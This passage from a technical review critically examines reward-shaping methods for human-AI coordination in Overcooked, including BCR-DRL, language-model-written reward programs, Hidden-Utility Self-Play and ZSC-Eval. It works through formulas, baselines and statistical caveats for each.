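| Rises from zero | 0 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Doubles | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halves | 2 | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| Falls to a fifth | 5 | 2.89 | 0.05 |
| Rises from −0.2 to 0.1 | −2 | 0.07 | 1.46 |

A reward that grows by 10% every epoch gets a weight of 0.94, and one that shrinks by 10% every epoch gets 1.08, though neither is obviously less stable. A reward that alternates between doubling and halving gets extra weight on average, about 1.21, but its weight is low in every epoch when the reward is high and high in every epoch when the reward is low.

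There is a case for lowering the weight of a reward that is improving. Hao and colleagues take a fast rise in the task reward as a sign that the agent has not yet explored enough, so it may make sense to keep exploring. But this weighting is harder to reconcile with their stated aim of moving gradually from exploration to exploitation, because when learning levels off, all the ratios approach 1 and all the weights return to 1, so the exploration reward is as strong as it would be without the formula.

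The weights swing most when averages are close to zero. Without stage rewards, a fall from 0.05 points per step to 0.01 corresponds to going from one soup per episode to one soup in five episodes. The ratio is then 5, so one poor epoch cuts the weight on the intrinsic rewards by about 95%. If the current average is zero, the ratio is undefined. When an agent earns task reward for the first time, the weight on that reward drops to 0.47 in that same epoch. Stage rewards make these cases less likely in Overcooked because they usually keep the task average above zero.

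The rule fails when the average reward is negative. An improvement from −0.4 to −0.2 gives a ratio of 2, the same as when a positive average halves, so the weight rises even though the agent has improved. When the average crosses zero, the ratio is negative and the weight can fall almost to zero. Rewards in Overcooked are never negative, but Hao and colleagues also tested BCR-DRL on a grid that the pair had to explore, where agents lose 0.5 points for revisiting a square and 1 for an invalid move. An agent that keeps revisiting squares could easily have a negative average.

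#### What the constants do

The 3 in the formula only scales the weights, although Hao and colleagues call it a softmax temperature. A temperature divides the ratios before the softmax and changes how far apart the weights are. In the example with ratios of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the task reward's share of the total weight from 21% to 13%. Replacing the 3 with a 6 would double all the weights and leave their shares unchanged. While all three rewards are active, this does not change which policy is best, so it is unsurprising that the same value worked in every environment they tried. A value of 3 also keeps the average weight at 1, which matches the task weight after the intrinsic rewards are gone.

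The designer's hand-set constants inside the two intrinsic rewards largely determine the balance between them, and the weights adjust it a little. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, $\lambda$ was 1 for the self-motivated reward and 0.02 for the human-motivated one, a factor of 50. For the weights to cancel that factor, the human-motivated ratio would have to exceed the self-motivated one by $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, but a gap of a few tenths is more typical of steady learning. In Coordination Ring, the constants were 0.2 and 0.01, a factor of 20.

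### The cutoff

Because the weights drift back to 1, they don't end exploration on their own, so BCR-DRL sets both intrinsic weights to zero and the task weight to 1 from a chosen epoch onwards. Hao and colleagues chose epoch 100 for Cramped Room, 150 for Asymmetric Advantages and 300 for Coordination Ring. In Cramped Room, they placed the cutoff where the training curve bends, and the agent performed worse when they waited until epoch 150.

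This is another fixed schedule, but it removes the intrinsic rewards in one step instead of fading them out gradually. To choose the cutoff epoch, the designer needs to see how the task reward grows in that layout, which usually requires at least one earlier training run. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff needs calibrating for each environment. Without the weights, training in Cramped Room became unstable after about 100 epochs. But the cutoff would have removed the intrinsic rewards at that point too, so the instability does not show that the softmax formula helped.

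An abrupt cutoff also makes the critic inaccurate, because its value estimates still include future intrinsic rewards. If these rewards averaged 1 point per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimates will be too high by up to about 98 points, almost the value of five soups. Until the critic adjusts, many good actions will look worse than expected.

Once the cutoff has passed and the stage rewards have faded, the agent trains only on the sparse reward it earns with its training partner. PPO_BC has the same final objective when it trains with the same clone. The two methods therefore have the same optimal policies, and any lasting difference between them comes from which policy each one reaches in training.

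An exploration reward can be valuable even if it is removed partway through training. In Counter Circuit, an agent trained only on the task reward may never try passing onions across the counter. An agent with an exploration reward might discover this strategy before the cutoff and keep using it afterwards because it produces more soup. Habits that earned only the exploration reward should gradually disappear if training continues long enough. But removing the reward, like potential-based shaping, cannot correct a wrong model of the human.

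### Context without a partner

The weights also do not capture how an individual partner behaves. They are based on three averages per epoch, taken over every step of many episodes. A partner who blocks the doorway for half an episode and helps for the other half could produce the same averages, and therefore the same weights, as one who is moderately useful throughout.

BCR-DRL trains the agent with a human model whose policy never changes, so apart from chance, the average human-motivated reward changes between epochs only because the agent's policy has changed. In Cramped Room, the weight on this reward gradually increased during training. Hao and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its focus to the human as more data about human behaviour became available. However, the formula raises the weight when the human-motivated reward has grown more slowly, or fallen faster, than the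 other rewards, and it doesn't include the amount of data.

### Diagnosing how the agents play

Average rewards show that a pair of agents is doing badly, but not why. The two may be stuck in a corridor, or one may be waiting for onions that the other never brings. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) try to use information about why agents do badly by having a language model rewrite the reward function between training runs.

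The language model receives a description of the task and of the data the simulator records at each step. It writes a short program that uses those data to compute an extra reward for each agent, which the training code adds to the sparse reward. Automatic checks reject programs that crash or produce different outputs for the same input, and clipping keeps the rewards within bounds. If a program fails with an error, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

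In each of two rounds, the language model writes four reward programs. Urgun and Gungor train a pair of agents from scratch with each program, using a multi-agent version of PPO in which the agents share a critic during training but choose their own actions. They rank the programs by sparse reward alone, so a program cannot rank higher just by giving larger bonuses. After the first round, the language model receives the scores and three diagnostic measures before writing the next four programs.

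Action coupling is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies to put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(A_1;A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)\,H(A_2)}}$$

Suppose each agent goes left or right equally often, and they choose the same direction 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.368 nats, each agent's entropy is 0.693 nats, and the coupling is 0.53.

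Incentive alignment is the correlation between the extra rewards that the two agents receive from step to step. It is close to 1 if they tend to gain and lose together. Payoff imbalance compares their total extra rewards. If one agent collects 30 points and the other 10, the imbalance is $20/40$, or 0.5.

High diagnostic values do not necessarily mean good teamwork. Two agents that keep blocking each other in a doorway have strongly coupled actions. Actions can also be coupled because both agents respond to the same event, such as a soup finishing, rather than to each other. A program that always gives both agents identical rewards has perfect alignment however they play, provided the rewards change. These weaknesses matter less because the diagnostics only guide the language model, while the sparse reward determines which program is selected.

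Urgun and Gungor compared the winning programs with training on the sparse reward alone. Episodes lasted 200 steps, half the usual length.

| Layout | Sparse reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |

The gains are largest where the agents get in each other's way or depend on each other. The paper reports a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries in Coordination Ring. The scores rise by about that factor, but the listed delivery counts rise 51-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode. The baseline count is also inconsistent with the baseline score, since 0.15 soups would earn 3 points, not 13.

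Action coupling rose from round to round in all four layouts. The payoff imbalance fell substantially in Forced Coordination, which makes sense because neither agent can serve a soup without the other. If only one receives useful rewards, the other has little to learn from.

The comparison does not establish that the diagnostics caused the improvement. The baseline agents had no stage rewards, so any sensible rewards for putting onions in pots, including the hand-set ones from 2019, might have helped a lot. A fair test would add those hand-set rewards as a baseline, along with a language model given only the scores. The reported scores also come from the best of four programs in each round, and their error ranges describe variation between test episodes, not between training runs. Each agent learned alongside its partner, with no human model, so the results show how well a pair can train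 together, not whether either agent could work with a person.

### A framework for rewards that change

Bahrpeyma offers a way to compare these methods. Reward shaping is dynamic if the shaping rule itself changes during training:

$$R'_k=R+F_{\theta_k},\qquad \theta_{k+1}=U(\theta_k,\mathcal I_{k+1})$$

$R$ is the task reward, $\theta_k$ contains the current settings of the shaping term $F$, and $U$ updates them using new information $\mathcal I$. A potential of 3 for holding a dish is static by this definition because the rule stays the same, even though the agent's reward changes when it picks up a dish.

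Bahrpeyma's framework sorts methods into four groups. Some add a reward to the task reward, some replace the task reward, some move its points to different steps or score play against a different goal, and some leave it unchanged and adapt another part of training. The theorems about potential-based shaping apply directly only to added rewards. Bahrpeyma then classifies each method by what triggers a change, where the information comes from and what has been proved about the method.

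Fading stage rewards are additive and follow a schedule set by the designer. BCR-DRL is also additive in effect. Although it multiplies the task reward by a weight, that weight is always positive, so dividing all the rewards by it leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the form $R+F$. BCR-DRL's softmax weights respond to experience, while its cutoff follows a schedule. Neither method has been proven to preserve the optimal policies while the extra rewards are active.

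BCR-DRL uses the task reward as an input but, unlike some other methods, does not search for weights that would increase it. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) estimates how a change in the shaping weights would affect the true task return and adjusts them to increase that return, so it can learn to ignore a harmful shaping reward. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) trains a teacher that adjusts the weights as a student's ability grows, and Bahrpeyma reports that it improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. If the partner is a human model, such a method would raise the score with that model, including any part of the score that depends on the model's mistakes.

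A language model generates Urgun and Gungor's reward programs, which are additive and adapt to measured performance. Each reward function stays fixed during a training run, so the programs adapt only between runs. Testing every program on the sparse reward is a practical safeguard, but it does not prove that the best policy under the new reward is also the best policy for the task.

Bahrpeyma counts six additive performance-driven methods, none of which has a proof that it preserves the optimal policies exactly. The review is not a systematic survey, so other methods may have such a proof, and nothing in the mathematics rules one out. For example, a language model could write a potential for each kitchen state instead of a reward. Even a badly chosen potential would leave the optimal policies unchanged, provided that the partner is fixed and the potential is zero at the end of each episode.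 Müller and Kudenko (2026) similarly learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model. Bahrpeyma could not confirm that their guarantee holds, because their method recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the potential changes. PPO would avoid that particular problem because it discards its data after each update.

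## What the BCR-DRL experiments show

Hao and colleagues tested BCR-DRL in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, three of the five standard Overcooked layouts. In each, the agent trained with one behaviour-cloned human model and was tested with a different one. They ran the training 5 times per layout and the test for 2,000 episodes. They compared BCR-DRL with PPO_BC and with an agent that received the social influence reward.

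The abstract reports about 20% more sparse reward and about 38% better sample efficiency than "state-of-the-art baselines". The two figures come from different kitchen layouts, and neither comes from Coordination Ring. The table shows the results alongside the settings chosen for each layout.

| Layout | Main result | Epoch at which intrinsic rewards stop | Constants for the self-motivated / human-motivated reward |
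|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | About 20% more sparse reward | 100 | 1 / 0.02 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Convergence at about epoch 130 instead of 210 | 150 | 1 / 0.02 |
| Coordination Ring | Little gain | 300 | 0.2 / 0.01 |

### More soup in Cramped Room

If a pair would otherwise serve ten soups in an episode, a 20% gain means two more. Hao and colleagues plot their scores without listing them, so it is hard to say how many extra soups the gain represented in their tests.

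Because BCR-DRL and PPO_BC end up with the same objective, BCR-DRL could not have beaten PPO_BC in training if PPO_BC had found the best policy for the clone. A lasting gain there therefore means that PPO_BC settled on a worse policy than it could have found, which is the kind of failure that exploration rewards are supposed to prevent. Longer training or a better-chosen entropy bonus might also have prevented it. (The test used another clone, so part of the gain could come from a policy that happened to transfer better.)

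The comparison is also less convincing if PPO_BC was trained without the initial self-play that Carroll and colleagues used, because that makes it a weaker baseline.

The 2,000 test episodes make the experiment look more precise than it is. They reduce the noise from lucky and unlucky episodes, but there were still only 5 independently trained agents per method. If scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ between training runs and $\sigma_e$ between episodes, the standard error of a method's average is roughly

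$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{2000}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 15 points and $\sigma_e$ is 30. The standard error is then 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the 100 test episodes that Carroll and colleagues used. Running twenty times as many episodes therefore reduces the standard error by only 0.6 points.

Suppose the baseline scores 150 and BCR-DRL scores 180, with five training runs each. If runs vary by 15 points, the difference has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the 30-point gain is more than three standard errors and probably real. If runs vary by 30 points, as Kang and colleagues found for their agents in Counter Circuit, the standard error is 19 points and the same gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. Five runs could be enough to detect a gain of this size, but only if the runs were fairly consistent.

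### Faster training in Asymmetric Advantages

The 38% figure is the reduction in epochs before convergence: $(210-130)/210=0.38$. The same result could be reported as a 62% increase in speed, since 210 is 62% more than 130. Neither figure includes the extra computation for the human-motivated reward, which requires the program to work out what the agent's policy would do if only the human had acted.

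Convergence is an awkward measure of efficiency because someone has to judge when a noisy curve has flattened, and a method may level off early at a low score. The number of epochs needed to reach a fixed score, such as 200 points, would be a better measure.

BCR-DRL converged at about epoch 130, and its intrinsic rewards continued until epoch 150, so the choice of cutoff cannot have caused the early convergence. The two reward constants were also the same as in Cramped Room. The speed-up is therefore less likely than the 20% gain to depend on layout-specific tuning.

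Learning the task sooner in Asymmetric Advantages is useful, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would coordinate well with a partner whose habits differ from those of its training partners. In this kitchen, the self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues scored almost as well with strangers as with their own training partners.

Coordination Ring is a better test of that, because the players have to settle which way round to go. Both groups found a large cross-play loss there, but BCR-DRL gained little. PPO_BC may already have been close to the best response to the clone, in which case no reward could have added much. Alternatively, the exploration rewards may have been too weak. Hao and colleagues set the self-motivated constant to a fifth of its value in the other two kitchens, and the human-motivated constant to half. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent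 directly with the test clone as their "gold standard". Doing the same here would help to separate these explanations, because the agent's score would show how much room for improvement was left.

### Changing the human model

Testing an agent with a second clone is better than testing it with its training partner. The agent can learn to exploit its partner's habits, such as always stepping back from a collision, and a different clone may not share them.

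The influence-rewarded agent's performance dropped when the human model changed, as one would expect if it had learned how to influence one particular clone. Suppose the training clone reacts like the person in the doorway example, so that hovering there gives the agent an influence reward of 0.368 nats per step. If the test clone turns away with probability 0.6 when the agent steps in and 0.4 when it doesn't, the same behaviour has an influence of only 0.020 nats. The agent receives no influence reward during the test, but it keeps the habits it learned from that reward in training.

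BCR-DRL's human-motivated reward may be less vulnerable to this because it depends on the probabilities in the agent's own policy, not on how far the clone's probabilities shift. But the clone still determines which situations the agent practises and how much soup each action leads to, so BCR-DRL can also learn the wrong habits if the clone is inaccurate.

The drop also makes the influence agent a less demanding baseline. Unlike the partners in Jaques and colleagues' experiments, a fixed clone can't learn to ignore unhelpful influence. Beating an influence agent trained with such a clone is evidence against using the influence reward in this setting, but only modest evidence for BCR-DRL.

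The agent did not train with the second clone, but that clone closely resembles the first, so it is a limited test of how the agent coordinates with new partners. The two clones imitate different recordings from the same small pool of players, and neither adapts to what the agent does.

### How much could tuning explain?

In Cramped Room, the agent did worse with a later cutoff, and training became unstable without the context-aware weights. Neither ablation isolates the effect of the softmax formula. A test that did would keep all three weights at 1 until epoch 100, then remove the intrinsic rewards exactly as BCR-DRL does. If that agent did as well as BCR-DRL, the benefit would come from the cutoff.

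A second useful comparison would give PPO_BC a stronger entropy bonus and switch it off at the same epoch. The self-motivated reward overlaps heavily with that bonus. (The two aren't identical. A reward for unusual actions enters the return, so the agent can also seek out situations in which it expects to act unpredictably later, whereas the usual bonus only makes the policy less predictable in the situations already visited.)

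Tuning can raise a reported score by finding settings that really are better for that kitchen, or by picking out settings that happened to get lucky training runs. The effect of luck can be large with 5 runs. If a researcher tries ten equally good settings and reports the one with the highest average, the reported score will exceed that setting's true score by about 1.54 standard errors on average. With the standard errors from the earlier example, that is 10 points if runs vary by 15 points and 21 points if they vary by 30. On a baseline of 150, luck alone would then produce an apparent gain of 7% or 14%.

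These figures are hypothetical, and they assume that the researcher reports the same runs used to choose the settings and tries only one setting for the baseline. But they show that selection could account for a substantial part of a 20% gain without any bad intent. It takes little extra work to avoid this problem by choosing the settings first, then training again with new random seeds and reporting only those runs.

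New seeds would remove the luck but not the layout-specific advantage. A designer may accept that advantage if the agent will always work in one kitchen. For a method meant for many kitchens, the relevant score is the one BCR-DRL gets with settings chosen on other layouts. Reusing the Cramped Room constants in Asymmetric Advantages is some evidence that they can transfer. Coordination Ring needed different constants and a cutoff three times as late as Cramped Room's, which suggests they don't always.

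Tuning also uses up some of the training time BCR-DRL saves. In Asymmetric Advantages, the method saved about 80 epochs per run, so one 150-epoch trial run to choose the cutoff would cancel the savings from nearly two later runs. PPO_BC needs tuning as well, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same total number of training steps, including trial runs.

### A grid with a random partner

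Hao and colleagues found that BCR-DRL also worked outside Overcooked, in their Exploration environment. There, the agent and a partner try to cover a grid, with penalties for revisited squares and invalid moves. The partner acts once every 10 steps and chooses its actions at random.

This is evidence that the method isn't limited to the kitchen task. But Hao and colleagues trained a new agent for the grid, with the random partner present during training. An unseen-partner test instead keeps the trained policy fixed and replaces the partner. The kitchen agents could not have taken part in the grid test, because they had learned to act on a different kind of observation. Success in both environments means that the same training procedure can produce a suitable agent for each task.

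A random partner is also a strange stand-in for a person. Its past moves don't help the agent predict its next one, it has no goal to infer, and no convention would help. The agent's best approach is to cover the grid efficiently and treat the partner's occasional moves as noise. A person who usually works from left to right is still somewhat unpredictable, but an agent that notices the habit can start on the right.

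The partner in this grid provides little human behaviour for the human-motivated reward to use. That reward depends on what the agent would have observed if only the partner had acted. On nine steps out of ten, the partner does nothing, so this observation is just the grid as it was before the agent moved. On the tenth, it shows the result of one random move. Penalties also arrive immediately after a bad move, so the agent gets feedback far more often than it would from served soups alone. The grid is therefore a weaker test of how well BCR-DRL handles sparse rewards and human behaviour, the two problems it is meant to address.

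### The baselines and the missing kitchens

Hao and colleagues presented BCR-DRL, a peer-reviewed method, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna in October 2025. PPO_BC and the influence reward, which they used as comparisons, were by then six and seven years old. Both are sensible comparisons for the narrow question of whether BCR-DRL's rewards improve training with a fixed human model. They don't support a claim to the state of the art in human-AI coordination, because neither trains with a partner population.

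Two methods that do, fictitious co-play and HiPT, were already available. The experiments don't show whether BCR-DRL beats them, or whether its rewards would improve them if a designer used both.

The missing layouts, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, matter at least as much. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because Carroll and colleagues' clones of human players performed much worse there, and success with a poor imitation of a person is weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with people.

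Yet BCR-DRL should help most in the two omitted kitchens, if rewards for unusual actions do help with sparse reward and hidden strategies. Forced Coordination gives no sparse reward until both players do their part, and an agent in Counter Circuit that settles too early on carrying onions around will miss the quicker strategy of passing them over the counter. A failure in these kitchens would also be informative, particularly if it came from exploring alongside a clone that often got stuck.

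*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), which cites BCR-DRL, covers all five layouts and suggests that the three in the BCR-DRL experiments probably require simpler coordination. That seems right for Asymmetric Advantages but more doubtful for Coordination Ring, because separately trained agents do so badly there.

Ahmad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on BCR-DRL, tested their method, which uses partner-aware skills, in all five layouts with both people and trained partners. This is the closest thing to a follow-up, but the method and its intrinsic reward differ from BCR-DRL's, so the results don't show how BCR-DRL would perform in a wider test.

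### Preliminary trials with people

Hao and colleagues mention preliminary trials with real people but don't report the number of participants, the layouts, the scores or the agents used for comparison, so the remark is weak evidence. No replication or full human study of BCR-DRL appears to have been published by October 2026.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a study of methods other than BCR-DRL with 73 people. Each participant was randomly assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring and played a 200-step episode with each of six kinds of agent. For each kind, the program picked one of 8 separately trained agents at random, so the results did not depend on a single training run. A similar study of BCR-DRL could pick at random from its 5 trained agents per layout.

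The participants also rated whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating. A score alone may not reflect these qualities, because an agent might raise the sparse reward by doing nearly all the cooking while the person stands aside. That would count as a success in every BCR-DRL experiment.

A gain measured with a clone may not carry over to people. PPO_BC's advantage over self-play was smaller with real players than with the human proxy, and a 20% gain over PPO_BC with a clone could shrink in the same way. It could also grow if exploration prepared the agent for situations that the clone rarely created.

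## Varying rewards to represent different human preferences

BCR-DRL changes the agent's reward and keeps a single human model as its partner. Researchers can also give different rewards to many simulated partners, so that the agent practises with partners with different preferences. Potential-based shaping would be useless for this, because the extra reward is meant to change the partner's behaviour.

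Yu and colleagues illustrate the need for such partners with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points, but a mixed soup earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice.

Yu and colleagues trained an agent for this kitchen with fictitious co-play. Its self-play partners all maximised the same score, so they learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the final agent. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot and spoiled the soup.

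Training more partners on the same reward would probably not have helped, because cooking tomatoes is a mistake under that reward, but a small change to a partner's reward makes it the right choice. Suppose a pair can serve either ten onion soups in an episode, for 200 points, or eight tomato soups, for 160. If the partner also gets $b$ points for each tomato it puts in a pot, it gets $160+24b$ points for cooking tomatoes, which exceeds 200 when $b$ is more than about 1.7.

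### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method that Yu and colleagues developed, trains many partners with rewards of this kind. Each partner's reward is a weighted sum of game events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$, such as an onion going into a pot, has just happened, and $w_k$ is the number of points the event earns. The reward is "hidden" because the partner's teammate does not receive it.

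The program picked the weights at random from short lists. In the onion-only kitchens, picking up an onion, putting one in a pot and picking up a finished soup could each be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. Picking up a dish could be worth 0 or 10, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. The ordinary reward for a served soup either counted or did not. These lists allow 216 combinations, and the program drew 36.

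For each draw, the program trains a pair of agents from scratch. The partner learns to maximise its hidden reward while its teammate learns to maximise the task reward. A partner that loses 10 points for every delivery may learn to fill pots and leave the deliveries to its teammate.

Different weights often produce much the same behaviour, so the program keeps only half of the partners. It counts how often each event happens when a partner plays, and measures the diversity of a set $S$ of partners as

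$$ED(S)=\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\,\big|N_k^{(i)}-N_k^{(j)}\big|$$

$N_k^{(i)}$ is the average count of event $k$ for partner $i$, and $c_k$ is 1 divided by the highest count of that event for any partner. The program starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that raises $ED$ the most. For example, if the highest counts per episode are 30 onions put in pots and 10 deliveries, and the starting partner has 30 onions and no deliveries, a partner with 27 onions and no deliveries differs from it by only 0.1. A partner with no onions and 10 deliveries differs by 2, so the program adds that one. This greedy search may not find the most diverse set, but checking every possible set would take far too long.

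The 18 remaining partners join 18 others trained on the ordinary task reward. Finally, the program trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36. This agent is trained to maximize the task reward, whatever its partner's reward. A recurrent layer lets it take its partner's earlier actions into account.

#### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy a person might follow, there is a hidden reward under which that policy is part of a Nash equilibrium. The person's policy maximises the hidden reward, and the teammate's policy is the best response to the person's policy for the task.

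A hidden reward of zero everywhere satisfies this as stated, because every policy maximises it. The proof contains a more useful result because it adds an entropy bonus. A player's best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. The proof starts from the person's probabilities and derives a reward that would produce them.

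Suppose a person making a single choice picks up a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, a reward of 0 for the tomato and $\ln(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ for the onion gives $e^0=1$ and $e^{-1.39}=0.25$. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives 80% and 20% again. In a longer game, the construction also corrects for the rewards that each action leads to later.

The lemma applies only to people who don't adapt, because its policies depend only on the current state, as behaviour-cloned models do. Such a policy can't represent someone who stops using tomatoes after the agent has spoiled two soups.

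Yu and colleagues also prove that, for non-adaptive people, some distribution of hidden rewards would yield partners good enough to train a nearly optimal agent. Their proof builds this distribution from the true distribution of human policies, which nobody knows. It also allows any reward function, whereas HSP uses only weighted sums of a few events. The proof therefore supports the general idea of representing people by rewards, but does not show that 36 random draws from a short list represent them well.

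### Results with scripted partners and people

The largest gain was in Distant Tomato, with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in pots. HSP scored 277.9 with this partner, or about 14 soups per episode. Three methods that trained every partner on the task reward scored between 15.6 and 23.3, or roughly one soup.

The reward values chosen for tomatoes and onions helped HSP in this test. In Distant Tomato, a simulated partner received 0, 10 or 20 points for picking up a tomato, but −5, 0 or 5 for picking up an onion. These values biased the random search towards tomatoes.

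The final agent's reward also included stage rewards for this situation. The agent earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and needed more, and 5 for adding a tomato without lowering the pot's potential value. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards taught the agent to finish a partner's tomato soup but not to start one. In the other kitchens the stage rewards faded to zero, but here they only fell to half strength, so the agent never trained on the task reward alone. The appendix lists the same stage rewards for every method, but an agent whose partners never cook tomatoes has little chance to earn them. The result shows that the agent needed partners who cook tomatoes, but not whether such partners would have been enough without the extra rewards.

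HSP's lead was smaller with other scripted partners. In Counter Circuit, it scored 107.5 with a partner that kept leaving onions on the counters, compared with 88.9 for the best alternative. In Coordination Ring, HSP scored 121.2 with the same kind of partner, below an older method's 124.0.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with four kinds of agent and ranked them, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as much as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people disliked partners so fast that they left little to do.

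In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged about 157 points with people and the best alternative averaged about 136, a difference of one soup. Many Orders is a kitchen with three pots and three recipes. HSP averaged about 383 there and the others averaged at most 324, largely because HSP used the middle pot, which the other agents tended to ignore. The methods scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring.

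In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score of the four agents, about 319 points, and fictitious co-play had the highest, about 336. Scores varied by 60 to 80 points between games, so this difference could easily be chance, but HSP no longer had the large advantage it had shown with the scripted tomato partner. People who were told to score highly had good reason to cook onions, and all the agents could help with that.

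The agents still behaved differently when a person did use tomatoes. HSP correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot 1.41 times per game, and the other agents never did. Participants generally considered HSP the best partner in this kitchen. Yu and colleagues treat the participants' rankings as more important than the score, because an agent that lets people cook the soup they prefer may score lower if that soup takes longer. HSP ranked first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where people preferred an older method.

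### Older methods, retrained

HSP had little advantage with human proxies in the simpler kitchens. For these tests, Yu and colleagues retrained the older methods with the same number of training steps and pool size as HSP. The table gives the scores with Carroll and colleagues' human proxies. MEP, or maximum entropy population-based training, rewards a population of partners for acting differently from one another.

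| Layout and starting position | Best published score | Fictitious co-play, retrained | MEP, retrained | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, 1 | 141 | 283 | 292 | 300 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, 2 | 85 | 204 | 203 | 217 |
| Coordination Ring, 1 | 93 | 161 | 162 | 160 |
| Coordination Ring, 2 | 107 | 161 | 164 | 161 |
| Counter Circuit, 1 | 55 | 96 | 109 | 107 |
| Counter Circuit, 2 | 56 | 93 | 111 | 107 |

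In the first row, HSP scores 159 points above the best published score, but retrained MEP scores 151 points above it. Compared only with the published score, HSP would appear to more than double performance, but it improves on retrained MEP by just 8 points, or about 3%.

Several changes could explain the improvement in the older methods. The published version of MEP had a pool of 15 partners, no memory in the final agent, and updates based on games with one partner at a time. The retrained version had 36 partners, a recurrent layer, and updates that mixed games with many partners. The number of games played in parallel also mattered, since training with 50 or 100 became unstable and failed altogether in three of the five kitchens, so the researchers used 300.

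The tests of HSP's components are harder to interpret. Without the diversity filter, the score in Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139, which Yu and colleagues attribute to duplicate partners. The unfiltered pool contained all 36 biased partners and 18 trained on the task reward. Yet a pool of only the 36 biased partners, also unfiltered, scored about 158, so duplicates alone cannot have caused the drop.

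### Test partners made in the same way

Weighted event rewards can also be used to make partners for testing. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses them because human proxies are too similar to each other and self-play agents often resemble the partners that the tested agent trained with. It always adds the task reward to a partner's preferences, so that the partner does not sabotage the team, and it limits how many events can have a weight.

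Wang and colleagues also choose partners differently from HSP. They train a best response to each candidate and select partners whose best responses differ, because partners with very different event counts may call for the same response. For example, the agent should serve the soup whether its partner loves filling pots or hates delivering soup. Wang and colleagues measure how much the responses differ by the determinant of a matrix of similarities between them. For two responses represented by unit vectors with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is about 0.02 when $c = 0.99$ and 0.96 when $c = 0.2$.

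This is a sensible way to avoid testing the same skill repeatedly. But if the training and test partners both come from weighted sums of similar events, the test favours methods like HSP. An agent could do well with all of these partners and still struggle with a person whose habits the events don't cover. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the same events in its Overcooked tests, so choices made for one set of experiments can affect results for years.

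### Different stage rewards for the same task

Partners can also behave differently because their designers used different stage rewards, even if they share the goal of serving soup. For example, two companies' self-driving cars may both have to reach a destination but weight speed and safety differently. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) train agents to work with such partners in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*.

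In their version of Overcooked, a shaping is a list of six weights between 0 and 10. Three are for putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The others reward an agent for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. The researchers compared four ways of choosing ten shapings:

- Random selection draws every weight independently, so some shapings may turn out nearly the same.
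- A stratified grid divides each weight's range into ten equal parts, takes one value from each part, and combines the values at random. Every part of every range then appears exactly once.
- A small neural network learns to predict sparse reward from 41 shapings that the researchers had already tried. It scores 1,000 random shapings, and the program keeps those with the highest predictions.
- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the same 41 examples with their results, along with the code for the game and the agent. The prompt asks for ten shapings that should perform well and produce different policies. The first one in its reply had weights of 9, 10 and 7 for the three events and 9, 0 and 2 for the distances.

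For each of the ten shapings, the researchers trained a population with TrajeDi, an existing method that encourages partners to play in different ways and trains a final agent to work with all of them. The ten final agents vote at each step, and the team takes the action that most of them choose.

The test partners were trained with ordinary multi-agent PPO and randomly chosen shapings. The table shows the average sparse reward in three kitchens.

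| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Vote of ten, all with the same shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Vote of ten, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
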